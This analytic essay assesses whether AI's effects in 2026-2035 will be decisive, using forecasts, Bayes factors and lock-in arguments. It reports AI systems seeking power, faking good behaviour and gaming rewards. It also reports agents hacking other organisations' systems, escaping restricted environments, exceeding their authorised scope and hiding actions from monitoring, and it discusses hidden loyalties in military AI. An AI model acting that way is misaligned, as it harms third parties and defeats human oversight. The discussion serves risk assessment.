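The median answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The figure is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three people give chances of 60%, 80% and 100% that AGI arrives this century, and chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the three people's overall chances are 30%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 30%. If the first and third people swap their answers to the second question, the median for each question stays the same, but the overall chances become 54%, 16% and 50%, with a median of 50%. To get the right figure, the organisers must multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

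A median year also doesn't give the probability for an earlier date. If we spread the 40% over the years to 2050 at a constant yearly probability, about 17% falls before the end of 2035. An expert who expects either a breakthrough soon or a long delay would give a higher probability for 2035 with the same median.

Definitions can change the answer by decades. The institute's panel forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a few specific tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median for a fuller version, which must also be able to assemble a model car, was October 2032. These forecasts are all for different events, so comparing their dates can't show which group is more optimistic. None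 of them is a forecast of the test claim either, because AGI could exist for years before it did a quarter of paid work. The panel's dates may also be too late, since experts in the 2022 tournament thought some AI results were unlikely that soon happened.

Financial markets provide an indirect forecast. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save, so lenders must offer them higher interest. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is

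r = d + θg

where d is impatience, g is expected growth and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With d at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, while growth of 10% gives 11%. In late 2025 the American government could borrow for 30 years at about 2.5% above inflation, so bond investors were not expecting explosive growth. They may simply not have thought about it, or they may have doubted that they would share in the gains. The test is still useful because these people lose money if they are wrong.

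### Putting numbers on timing and size

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that about one worker in four worldwide has a job that generative AI could affect to any significant degree. The others mostly farm, build, cook, drive or care for people. To meet the timing criterion of a quarter of the world's paid work, AI would have to take over nearly all the work in the exposed jobs, or use robots to do a large part of the work in other jobs.

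Suppose there is a 40% chance that by about 2032 AI can do most desk work and a fair amount of physical work at a competitive price. That is well above what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies and a little below what the Metaculus date for the fuller system implies. It seems reasonable because experts have tended to expect AI's abilities later than they arrived. Suppose also that, if AI can do this, there is a 35% chance that employers hand over enough work to meet the criterion by the end of 2035. The chance of both is 14%. A catastrophe that killed 100 million people would also meet the criterion, and estimates of the chance of one within ten years range from well under 1% to Hubinger's more than 10%. Adding 3 percentage points for such a catastrophe gives about 17%.

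If AI meets the timing criterion, it will probably meet the size criterion too. A technology that takes over a quarter of all paid work in a decade should be able to double incomes or extend lives by several years over the next half-century, or do comparable damage if its owners keep the gains. A 70% chance of meeting the size criterion in that case seems fair, which makes the chance of meeting both about 12%.

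Someone convinced by Narayanan and Kapoor might put the chance that AI becomes capable enough at 15% and the chance that work is handed over to it in time at 10%. These multiply to 1.5%, before adding anything for catastrophe. Someone convinced by the AI Futures Project might use 80% and 70%, which multiply to 56%. The handover accounts for slightly more of this difference than ability does, yet people who argue about AI timelines give it far less attention. Better surveys of the hours of work that AI has taken over would therefore be at least as useful to an assessor as another test of what the newest model can do.

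## Judging whether the decade's choices could be reversed later

Even if AI's effects come early enough and are large enough for the test claim, an assessor still has to judge whether they will persist and how much they depend on the decade's choices. These questions are connected because if a policy is easy to undo, a government that chose badly in 2030 can copy a better one in 2040, so its first choice matters less.

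Good changes tend to last because people want to keep them. Lasting harm needs more explanation because the people it hurts will try to stop it, so anyone who predicts it should say why those people would fail. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists the main possibilities as global catastrophe, human extinction, lock-in, and other lasting changes such as the end of all disease. For each way that AI might cause lasting harm, an assessor should ask what must be true for it to happen, how fast it would act and what could undo it.

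### Extinction and loss of control

Extinction lasts without anyone having to maintain it, but the effects of smaller disasters may not. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, yet West German output per person had passed its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. MacAskill thinks humanity would very likely recover even if an asteroid destroyed advanced civilisation, because people invented farming independently in several places and built industry within thousands of years, but a recovery that slow would not be complete by 2085. An AI-caused catastrophe that killed 100 million people would meet the test claim's timing criterion, but if health, schooling and incomes had recovered by about 2050, it would not meet the persistence criterion.

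Loss of control means that AI systems take power from people and keep it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided this danger into six claims about the years to 2070. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

- People will be able to build powerful AI that pursues goals, at a price they can afford: 65%.
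- They will have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
- Building it with the goals people intend will be much harder than building a version that only looks good enough to use: 40%.
- Some of the badly built systems will seek power over people in ways that do great damage: 65%.
- The damage will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power: 40%.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term future: 95%.

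These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures cover the period up to 2070, so anyone who applies them to this decade must also estimate how much of the risk falls before 2036.

People who expect AI to seek power usually argue that power helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Thorstad, also a philosopher, agrees that power is useful but says it doesn't follow that AI would pursue it at humanity's expense. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument works only if AI gives such things almost no weight.

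Thorstad also thinks the standard examples of bad goals are too mild to support the argument. One AI agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were simple systems, while a language model usually understands what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research.

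Thorstad's objection shows that instrumental convergence alone can't establish the danger. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence that AI is safe, because a system can know what people want and still do something else. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong, yet they attacked Hugging Face though nobody had asked them to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also cites early experiments in which language models seemed to fake good behaviour to serve longer-term goals. None of this comes close to showing that AI would try to disempower everyone. An assessor who finds Thorstad persuasive should lower Carlsmith's 65% for power-seeking, but not to zero.

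If AI took over, it might do so in days, and people would have little chance of reversing it. An AI could hide its aims until it had copied itself widely and broken into the systems people would use to shut it down. People can still correct the problem before then by withdrawing models that misbehave.

### Power in a few hands

A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who may desert him. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that obedient AI could remove this check by doing these people's jobs. A ruler could replace troops with drones and robots that follow every order. Insiders could also plant hidden instructions in military AI and use them to seize control later. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposal by the research group Forethought to audit AI systems for such "secret loyalties".

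A coup using AI-run armed forces could be over in days, but AI must first be able to run those forces, and someone must have put it in charge of them. That gives governments several years to require audits and keep humans in important posts. After a coup, only a foreign power or a failure of the AI could easily remove the new rulers.

Wealth could concentrate more slowly. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one with a head start stays richer by the same multiple. If growth keeps accelerating, the multiple rises. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose output at time t is e^(t²). A rival one unit of time ahead is richer by a factor of

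e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

This is about 20 when t is 1 and 148 when t is 2, although the head start hasn't changed.

Taxes, courts and elections can reverse ordinary concentrations of wealth. For example, the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, about forty years after John D. Rockefeller founded it. These remedies work only while judges and officials are independent of the people they have to restrain.

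### Values and institutions that AI keeps in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether AGI could keep a government and its values in place for millions of years. It starts with why past governments fell. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes changed when leaders died, when inventions such as the printing press spread new ideas, or when soldiers joined a revolt. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI officials wouldn't age or join a revolt. If the government also had far more power than anyone else, new inventions would be unlikely to bring it down.

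For this to work, the government must preserve its goals exactly, its AI must pursue them, the AI must stay faithful as it learns, and nobody else may become strong enough to interfere. Preserving the goals is the easiest part because computers can correct errors by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is

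3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

With five copies it falls to about 0.00001.

Keeping an AI faithful to its original values is harder, because what it learns may change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an original copy whenever a difficult case arises, or taking a vote among systems with different experiences. A vote corrects random errors but fails if every system's values change in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore less certain about this than about storage or defence.

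AI developers don't yet know how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. Rulers who want to use AI to lock in their values must solve this problem, whereas an AI takeover is likely only if people fail to solve it. It is therefore inconsistent for an assessor to give a very high probability to both lock-in by rulers and an AI takeover.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They add that it could happen gradually, with a government securing itself first for a few decades and then for a few centuries. Someone who doubts million-year lock-in can still believe that a regime founded in 2034 would survive until 2085, because lasting fifty years is much easier than lasting a million. The Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, both without AGI.

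### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose influence without a coup or an AI disobeying its operators. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill most of these roles, and competitors who use it outdo those who don't, this reason weakens, even though each replacement may look sensible at the time.

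Oil-rich countries provide a partial comparison. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its taxpayers, and many such governments are autocratic. But Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy. Good institutions can therefore survive oil wealth, at least if they exist before the money arrives.

This process would probably take decades, so even if it began before 2035, it could still be reversible in that year. Voters who still control their governments can tax AI companies or require that officials be human. Some groups could lose their influence much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI researchers can now refuse to work for a reckless company, but will lose most of this power once AI does the research.

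### Countries that fall behind

UNDP worries about a less dramatic kind of lasting harm. Philip Schellekens, the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, said AI is "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" after fifty years of convergence (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), AI is already disrupting many countries that lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit from it. For example, a call centre in Manila can lose business when a London company adopts AI, even if nobody in the Philippines uses it.

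LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) explains that the UNDP report's title refers to the first "Great Divergence", which the Industrial Revolution set off two centuries ago. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that British income per person was about three times China's in 1820, fifteen times in 1950 and less than four times in 2008. The gap lasted far longer than fifty years because factories needed capital, railways and engineers, and because industrial countries used their strength to conquer or coerce others. Late starters still had some control over it. Japan avoided colonisation and set out to industrialise after 1868, but it took about a century to match British incomes.

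Mobile phones spread much more evenly. Sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and more than 70 by 2015, although most of its people had never had a fixed line. Phones kept getting cheaper, and operators could make money from poor customers. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, had lifted 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. But catching up in phone use didn't close the region's income gap with the countries that designed the phones.

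AI use seems to be spreading more like phones than factories. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries, according to UNDP. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so use per person is still lower there. In some rich countries two people in three use AI, while in many low-income countries about 5% do. The spread of phones suggests that this gap could narrow quickly. Ownership of chips, data centres and leading models is more like ownership of factories, and the gap in ownership may last. Marwala's article for United Nations University proposes remedies that include targeted finance, shared computing resources and open platforms that local developers can adapt.

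A bad decade alone doesn't leave a country permanently behind. If AI added two percentage points to rich countries' yearly growth for ten years and nothing to poor countries', the income ratio between them would widen by 22% (1.02^10 = 1.22). If poor countries then grew one point faster than rich ones, the ratio would return to its earlier level in 20 years. The harm would persist only if something kept holding down poor countries' growth, such as the loss of the export jobs that helped earlier countries develop.

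### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broadest case for urgency. They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI matches human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow enormously.

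They estimate the effect on technology with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and the −2.4 for new ideas becoming harder to find. If S grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25%. To make it grow ten times as fast, effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years the total increase is

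21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows by a factor of ten million over the decade, well above that figure.

The margin depends on the model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Philip Trammell with an alternative in which researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would make technology grow 13 times as fast, at 19.6% a year instead of 1.5%, and ideas becoming harder to find would reduce this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that on this model their case "no longer seems clear".

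Their decade also begins soon after AI matches human researchers, rather than in 2025. If AI reached that point in 2032, the century of progress would run until about 2042, and only the first few years of that decade would fall within the test claim's window. The argument therefore supports a decisive period soon more strongly than a decisive period from 2026 to 2035.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a century of inventions arriving in ten years because people can't think ten times faster. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier. But speed alone doesn't make choices permanent, since the same ten years may also bring a century's worth of chances to reconsider. The case for acting now depends on which options would no longer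 be available later.

Many people who expect superintelligence think that nearly everything except making it safe can wait, because safe superintelligence could then solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some decisions but not for others:

| Matter to settle | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which new drugs to search for by hand | Yes | Later AI will search much faster |
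| How to control nanotechnology or tools that alter people's preferences | Mostly | They will probably arrive late, when better AI can help |
| How to govern the settlement of other solar systems | Yes, if countries agree not to send probes yet | A delay leaves time to deliberate |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting norms now that may last |
| Rules for resources in space | No | Countries may reach a major agreement around 2027, and the last one has stood for nearly 60 years |
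| Protection against people using AI to seize power | No | They could succeed with less advanced AI, then control the superintelligence |
| Who runs governments and AI companies | No | Leaders usually serve for years |

Agreements to share power also need to be made early, because people accept them more easily before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. The average is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such a promise would be very difficult to make binding, and it is hard to see who would enforce it against a winner strong enough to break it.

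### MacAskill's earlier doubt

In 2020 MacAskill advised altruists generally to save their money for later, better-informed people to use. Leaving decisions to superintelligence follows the same reasoning of handing a problem to a wiser decision-maker. He has since changed how much weight he gives to opportunities that disappear before that decision-maker arrives.

A calculation based on one of MacAskill's examples shows how the two positions fit together. Suppose we have a 60% chance of making the right decision now and our successors would have an 80% chance. If q is the chance that the choice closes before they can make it, and a closed choice is worth nothing, waiting is better when

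(1 − q) × 0.80 > 0.60

that is, when q is below 25%. MacAskill's earlier argument is about how much wiser our successors would be, and his work with Moorhouse gives reasons for thinking that q is high for certain decisions.

MacAskill had already called rapid technological progress the best argument for thinking our time unusually influential. If a few inventions determine the future, people are more likely to find one of them when they are inventing quickly. He has since told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. If AI reached that level so soon, it would partly resolve his old doubt that fast growth sets our century apart. It wouldn't resolve another problem he raised in 2020, that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable, so even people who live at an important time may not know how to use it.

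### Whether the danger will pass

The time-of-perils view requires the risk of extinction to fall later, and Thorstad calculates how much depends on this in another paper, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives and r the chance of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r)/r

Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and each century carries a 20% risk of ending humanity. The expected value of the future is then 4v. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5v, a gain of only v, because later dangers would probably soon end humanity anyway. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in each later century, the expected value is 800v, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v, a gain 200 times as large.

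Thorstad thinks common reasons for expecting the danger to fall and stay low, such as economic growth and the settlement of other planets, are too weak. MacAskill agrees in part, since a hostile superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could probably do so on two. Safe superintelligence might reduce the risk, but that claim also needs an argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years.

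The same reasoning applies to a single decade. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% in every decade, the risk is 2% this decade and about 10% over the following five combined. Preventing a catastrophe before 2036 would still save an enormous number of lives, but it wouldn't remove the risk over the next fifty years. A claim that this decade is decisive because of extinction risk needs a reason why the danger is concentrated in this decade or why this decade's precautions would also protect later ones.

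### Steering early or correcting later

Many people think societies will adapt to AI as they have to other technologies. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, there will be more time to notice harm and write rules. American deaths per mile driven have fallen by about 95% since the early 1920s, thanks to better roads, safer cars, driving tests and seat belts. Regulators can also act quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch and restored access about a month later, after OpenAI made changes.

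Adaptation can still come too late. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than governments can regulate it. Companies know more about their products than regulators do, pay higher salaries and lobby against new rules. In New York in the late nineteenth century, people died because electric companies put up dangerous power lines with hardly any regulation. Faster scientific progress would make the pacing problem worse.

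David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive and slow because businesses and daily life depend on it.

Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some workers who handled the additive soon died of lead poisoning. In 1926 a government committee that had only months to study a slow poison found no good grounds for banning it. By the time better evidence arrived, refineries and millions of engines relied on lead. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s, and lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters in about 15 years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

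People who trust societies to adapt can point out that every country eventually reversed the mistake of leaded petrol. But the reversal took half a century to begin in the United States, and it didn't help children whose brains lead had already damaged. Collingridge recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, which makes sense for AI because nobody knows which of today's policies will turn out to be mistakes. For example, a government that issues three-year licences instead of permanent ones can reconsider each one when it expires.

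### Putting numbers on persistence and choice

If AI meets the test claim's timing and size criteria, its effect will probably persist. People will want to keep the benefits, and AI that did a quarter of the world's work would be hard to remove even if it did harm. A 75% chance that the effect persists seems reasonable. The remaining 25% allows for harms that later governments correct and benefits that later turn into harms.

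The choice criterion is much harder to meet. It requires the probability that AI raises human development to differ by at least 50 percentage points between weak and strong policies. Removing a 10% chance of extinction would be important, but it can't change that probability by more than 10 points. Divergence between countries may hardly change it, because the world average can rise while poor countries fall behind. The difference would reach 50 points only if weak policies led to widespread harm that later governments couldn't repair, and strong policies prevented most of that harm.

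If the other three criteria are met, a 25% chance of meeting this one seems fair. Someone convinced by MacAskill and Moorhouse might say 50%, and someone who expects societies to adapt might say 5%. These figures are judgements, and an assessor should revise them as evidence emerges about which choices are becoming harder to reverse.

### Signs that a choice is closing

An assessor can check the following signs once a year. Each sign concerns a particular choice, so the assessor should name that choice first.

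- **Switching costs:** a government or hospital that could once have changed its AI supplier in months would now need years.
- **Lost skills:** an organisation tries to work without AI for a day and can't, because the people who knew how have left.
- **Dependent overseers:** regulators or judges rely on an AI company for money, staff or the tools they use to inspect it.
- **Automated force:** AI takes over police or military jobs in which people could have refused an order, and no independent auditor has checked it for hidden instructions.
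- **Known winners:** companies or countries oppose a limit that they supported before they knew they would be ahead.
- **Long commitments:** governments are about to sign a treaty or adopt a technical standard that has no review date.
- **Copies out of reach:** a developer releases a model that others can download, so nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous.
- **Slow procedures:** a regulator's fastest review takes longer than the time between one leading model and the next.
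- **Stalled catch-up:** poor countries use AI more each year, but their share of computing power and income keeps falling.
- **Failed reversals:** a government tries to undo a major AI policy, with public support and legal authority, and can't.

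## Weighing who makes the claim and what deadlines do

Most people hear that this decade is decisive from a speaker they already trust or distrust, long before they look at time horizons or adoption surveys. The fact that someone made the claim is itself evidence, and an assessor can give it a Bayes factor like any other. If a company leader would make the claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the Bayes factor is

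0.9/0.6 = 1.5

and a starting probability of 3% rises to 4.4%.

These two probabilities depend on both the leader's judgement and the leader's honesty. Suppose a leader would believe the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Suppose also that leaders who believe it always say so, and that half of those who don't believe it say it anyway because it is good for business:

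- if the claim is true: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
- if the claim is false: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

If only believers made the claim, the Bayes factor would be 0.8/0.2, or 4. If nine in ten disbelievers also made it, the factor would fall to 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. Proof of a leader's sincerity can therefore raise the factor to at most 4 in this example, because sincere people can still be wrong.

A leader's refusal to call the decade decisive can be more informative than a claim that it is. On the original figures, a refusal has a Bayes factor of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which divides the odds by four, while a claim multiplies them by only 1.5.

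The factor should reflect only information that is new to the assessor. If a leader cites METR's time horizons and the assessor has already weighed them, the leader is adding an opinion about familiar evidence, so the factor should be closer to 1.

### Who gains from saying it

Each kind of speaker has motives, apart from the truth, for calling the decade decisive or for denying that it is. A statement that goes against the speaker's motives is stronger evidence than one that fits them.

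| Speaker | Reason to speak regardless of the truth | A more informative statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | A product that sounds powerful attracts investors, staff and customers | "Our new model is not safe to sell" |
| Investors | Their shares gain if others expect fast growth and light regulation | Support for a rule that would cost them money |
| Campaigners | Urgency brings donations and attention | A lower estimate of the danger than last year's |
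| UN agencies | A problem that policy can solve gives them a role | Criticism of a powerful member state's AI policy |
| Security officials | The public blames them more for a missed threat than for a false alarm | Evidence that a rival country is behind |
| Sceptics | They have reputations and methods to defend | An admission that a forecast of theirs failed |

People who accuse others of self-interest often have interests too. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, divided those who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". By opportunists he meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from new competitors. That motive is plausible, but Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, which such regulation would hurt.

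Sceptics can be just as attached to a position. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, says he has probably fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising. Modis presented his figure as a rough idea, but someone who has spent a career fitting S-curves will tend to expect growth to level off.

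Temperament can bias people's views of AI, as money can. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed". People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to apply for campaigning jobs, so a campaigner may have held the belief before taking the job.

A speaker's bias makes a claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't by itself make the claim less likely to be true. Bias moves the Bayes factor towards 1, which leaves the assessor closer to the probability they had before hearing the claim. They should go below that probability only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Einstein's 1939 letter asked President Roosevelt to help find money for chain-reaction experiments, and Leo Szilard, who co-wrote it, was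 running such experiments. Someone who dismissed the letter as a request for funding would have been right that Szilard had an interest in the outcome, but wrong about whether a bomb could be built.

### What insiders know

Laboratory staff can reasonably reply that they have seen systems nobody else has. Anthropic's recent speed-up showed most clearly in unreleased models, so for some months its employees knew something important that outsiders could not have learned from public tests.

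People inside AI companies have an advantage mostly in judging what AI will be able to do and when. Someone who has used next year's model has no special knowledge of whether hospitals and insurers will hand their work over to it, or whether a parliament elected in 2040 will be able to reverse a law passed in 2030. The advantage is also temporary, because an assessor can record what an insider says about an unreleased model and check it when the model comes out.

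Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* in The Indian Express. He added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If he is right, these people understate their worry in public rather than hype it. But he named none of them. An anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory would test his claim much better, as long as most of the staff replied.

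People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to join an AI company, so even a perfect survey of AI company staff would cover an unusual group. Surveys of researchers have a similar problem. Fisher and Severini discuss polls by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom on when human-level AI would arrive. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the polls' creators had run, and only 31% of the people invited to the more recent poll answered. Those who answered were probably more likely than their colleagues to think the question worth asking.

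### Acts that cost something

Claims are easy to make, so people look for acts that a speaker would be unlikely to fake. The assessor should ask what the person or company gave up by acting, and then whether they would have done the same if the claim were false.

Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic by leaving after four months, when his shares needed six to vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also weakened his own case by admitting that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would happen as the race intensified, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

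Other motives are possible, since people leave jobs for many reasons and his post drew more than 125 million views. But the simplest explanation is that he believes what he said. The trouble with treating a resignation like his as evidence is that the laboratories employ thousands of people. Suppose 3,000 people work at them, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm even if the alarm is mistaken. The chance of at least one such resignation is

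1 − 0.999^3000 = 95%

so the news that one person has resigned has a Bayes factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The rate of resignations would tell us more, especially if it rose among people who had seen the same unreleased model. The many employees who stay are evidence too, though weak evidence, because they have salaries and shares to lose.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that earlier researchers had left with similar warnings, and that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. These staff took some risk by embarrassing their employer, but they kept their jobs, and Anthropic has always talked openly about the dangers of AI. Agreeing publicly therefore probably harmed them less than it would have at another company.

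Companies also acted. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, 11 days is about a tenth of one doubling, which is a real but small setback for a company in a close race.

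The obvious explanation for the pause is that OpenAI needed to repair its security, whether or not this decade is decisive. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's controls were inadequate and that the company knew it. It is hardly any evidence about the next fifty years, because a company that thought AI was an ordinary technology would also pause to fix security flaws.

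The same explanation fits two pauses in August. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company had recently disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

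OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to release the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests. The table above counts such admissions as informative, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could be liable for any damage it did. The company also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

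These acts would be stronger evidence if they were hard to explain any other way. If a laboratory gave up its lead for a year even though its model was safe and customers wanted it, an assessor would have to take its belief in a decisive period much more seriously. Even then, the act would prove only that the belief was sincere.

### Where technical expertise stops

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly not technical. They call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics and divide each by how confident its members are. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, and strong sceptics think such forecasts are worthless.

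According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute must take a position on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how we would know, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. The last depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than obstacles to further progress. They cite economists' estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that obstacles have been increasing relative to new ideas. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve in the same history where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, and knowing more about computer chips won't settle which of them is right.

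Fisher and Severini also describe how such predictions gain authority as people pass them on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. But the experts worked in a field where ideas like Kurzweil's were common, so their answers may have reflected the same assumptions, which looked more respectable as numbers. Political leaders then deferred to the experts. In June 2023, less than two weeks after Hinton and others signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the alarm was loudest from AI's developers and that the world must take it seriously.

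This argument is stronger against laws of history than against forecasts for the next ten years. Fisher and Severini say that answers to their three questions can't be proved scientifically, but a claim with an end date of 2035 doesn't require a theory of all technological change. An assessor can measure how much paid work AI does in 2030 without settling whether AI is truly intelligent. Their argument still shows the limits of a speaker's authority. An AI researcher is an expert on what models can do, but a historian or an economist may know more about the speed of social change.

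### Counting witnesses

If ten speakers each independently supplied a Bayes factor of 1.5, the combined factor would be 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise a starting probability of 3% to 64%. If all ten were repeating the same forecast, the combined factor would be only 1.5, and the probability would rise to 4.4%. An assessor therefore has to find out where each speaker got the idea.

When Guterres spoke about AI in 2023, he was relaying the developers' judgement, so his statement added almost no evidence about the technology. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction is harder to weigh. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, points out that Hubinger gave it in response to Coxon's post. The two men had also worked at the same company and presumably seen some of the same models. But Hubinger may have held his view for years, so the post may have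 prompted him to speak that week without shaping what he thinks. His estimate is therefore stronger evidence than a repetition of Coxon's claim, but weaker than a fully independent estimate.

Sceptics repeat one another too. A dozen columnists who doubt that AI will raise productivity may all be relying on one economist's paper.

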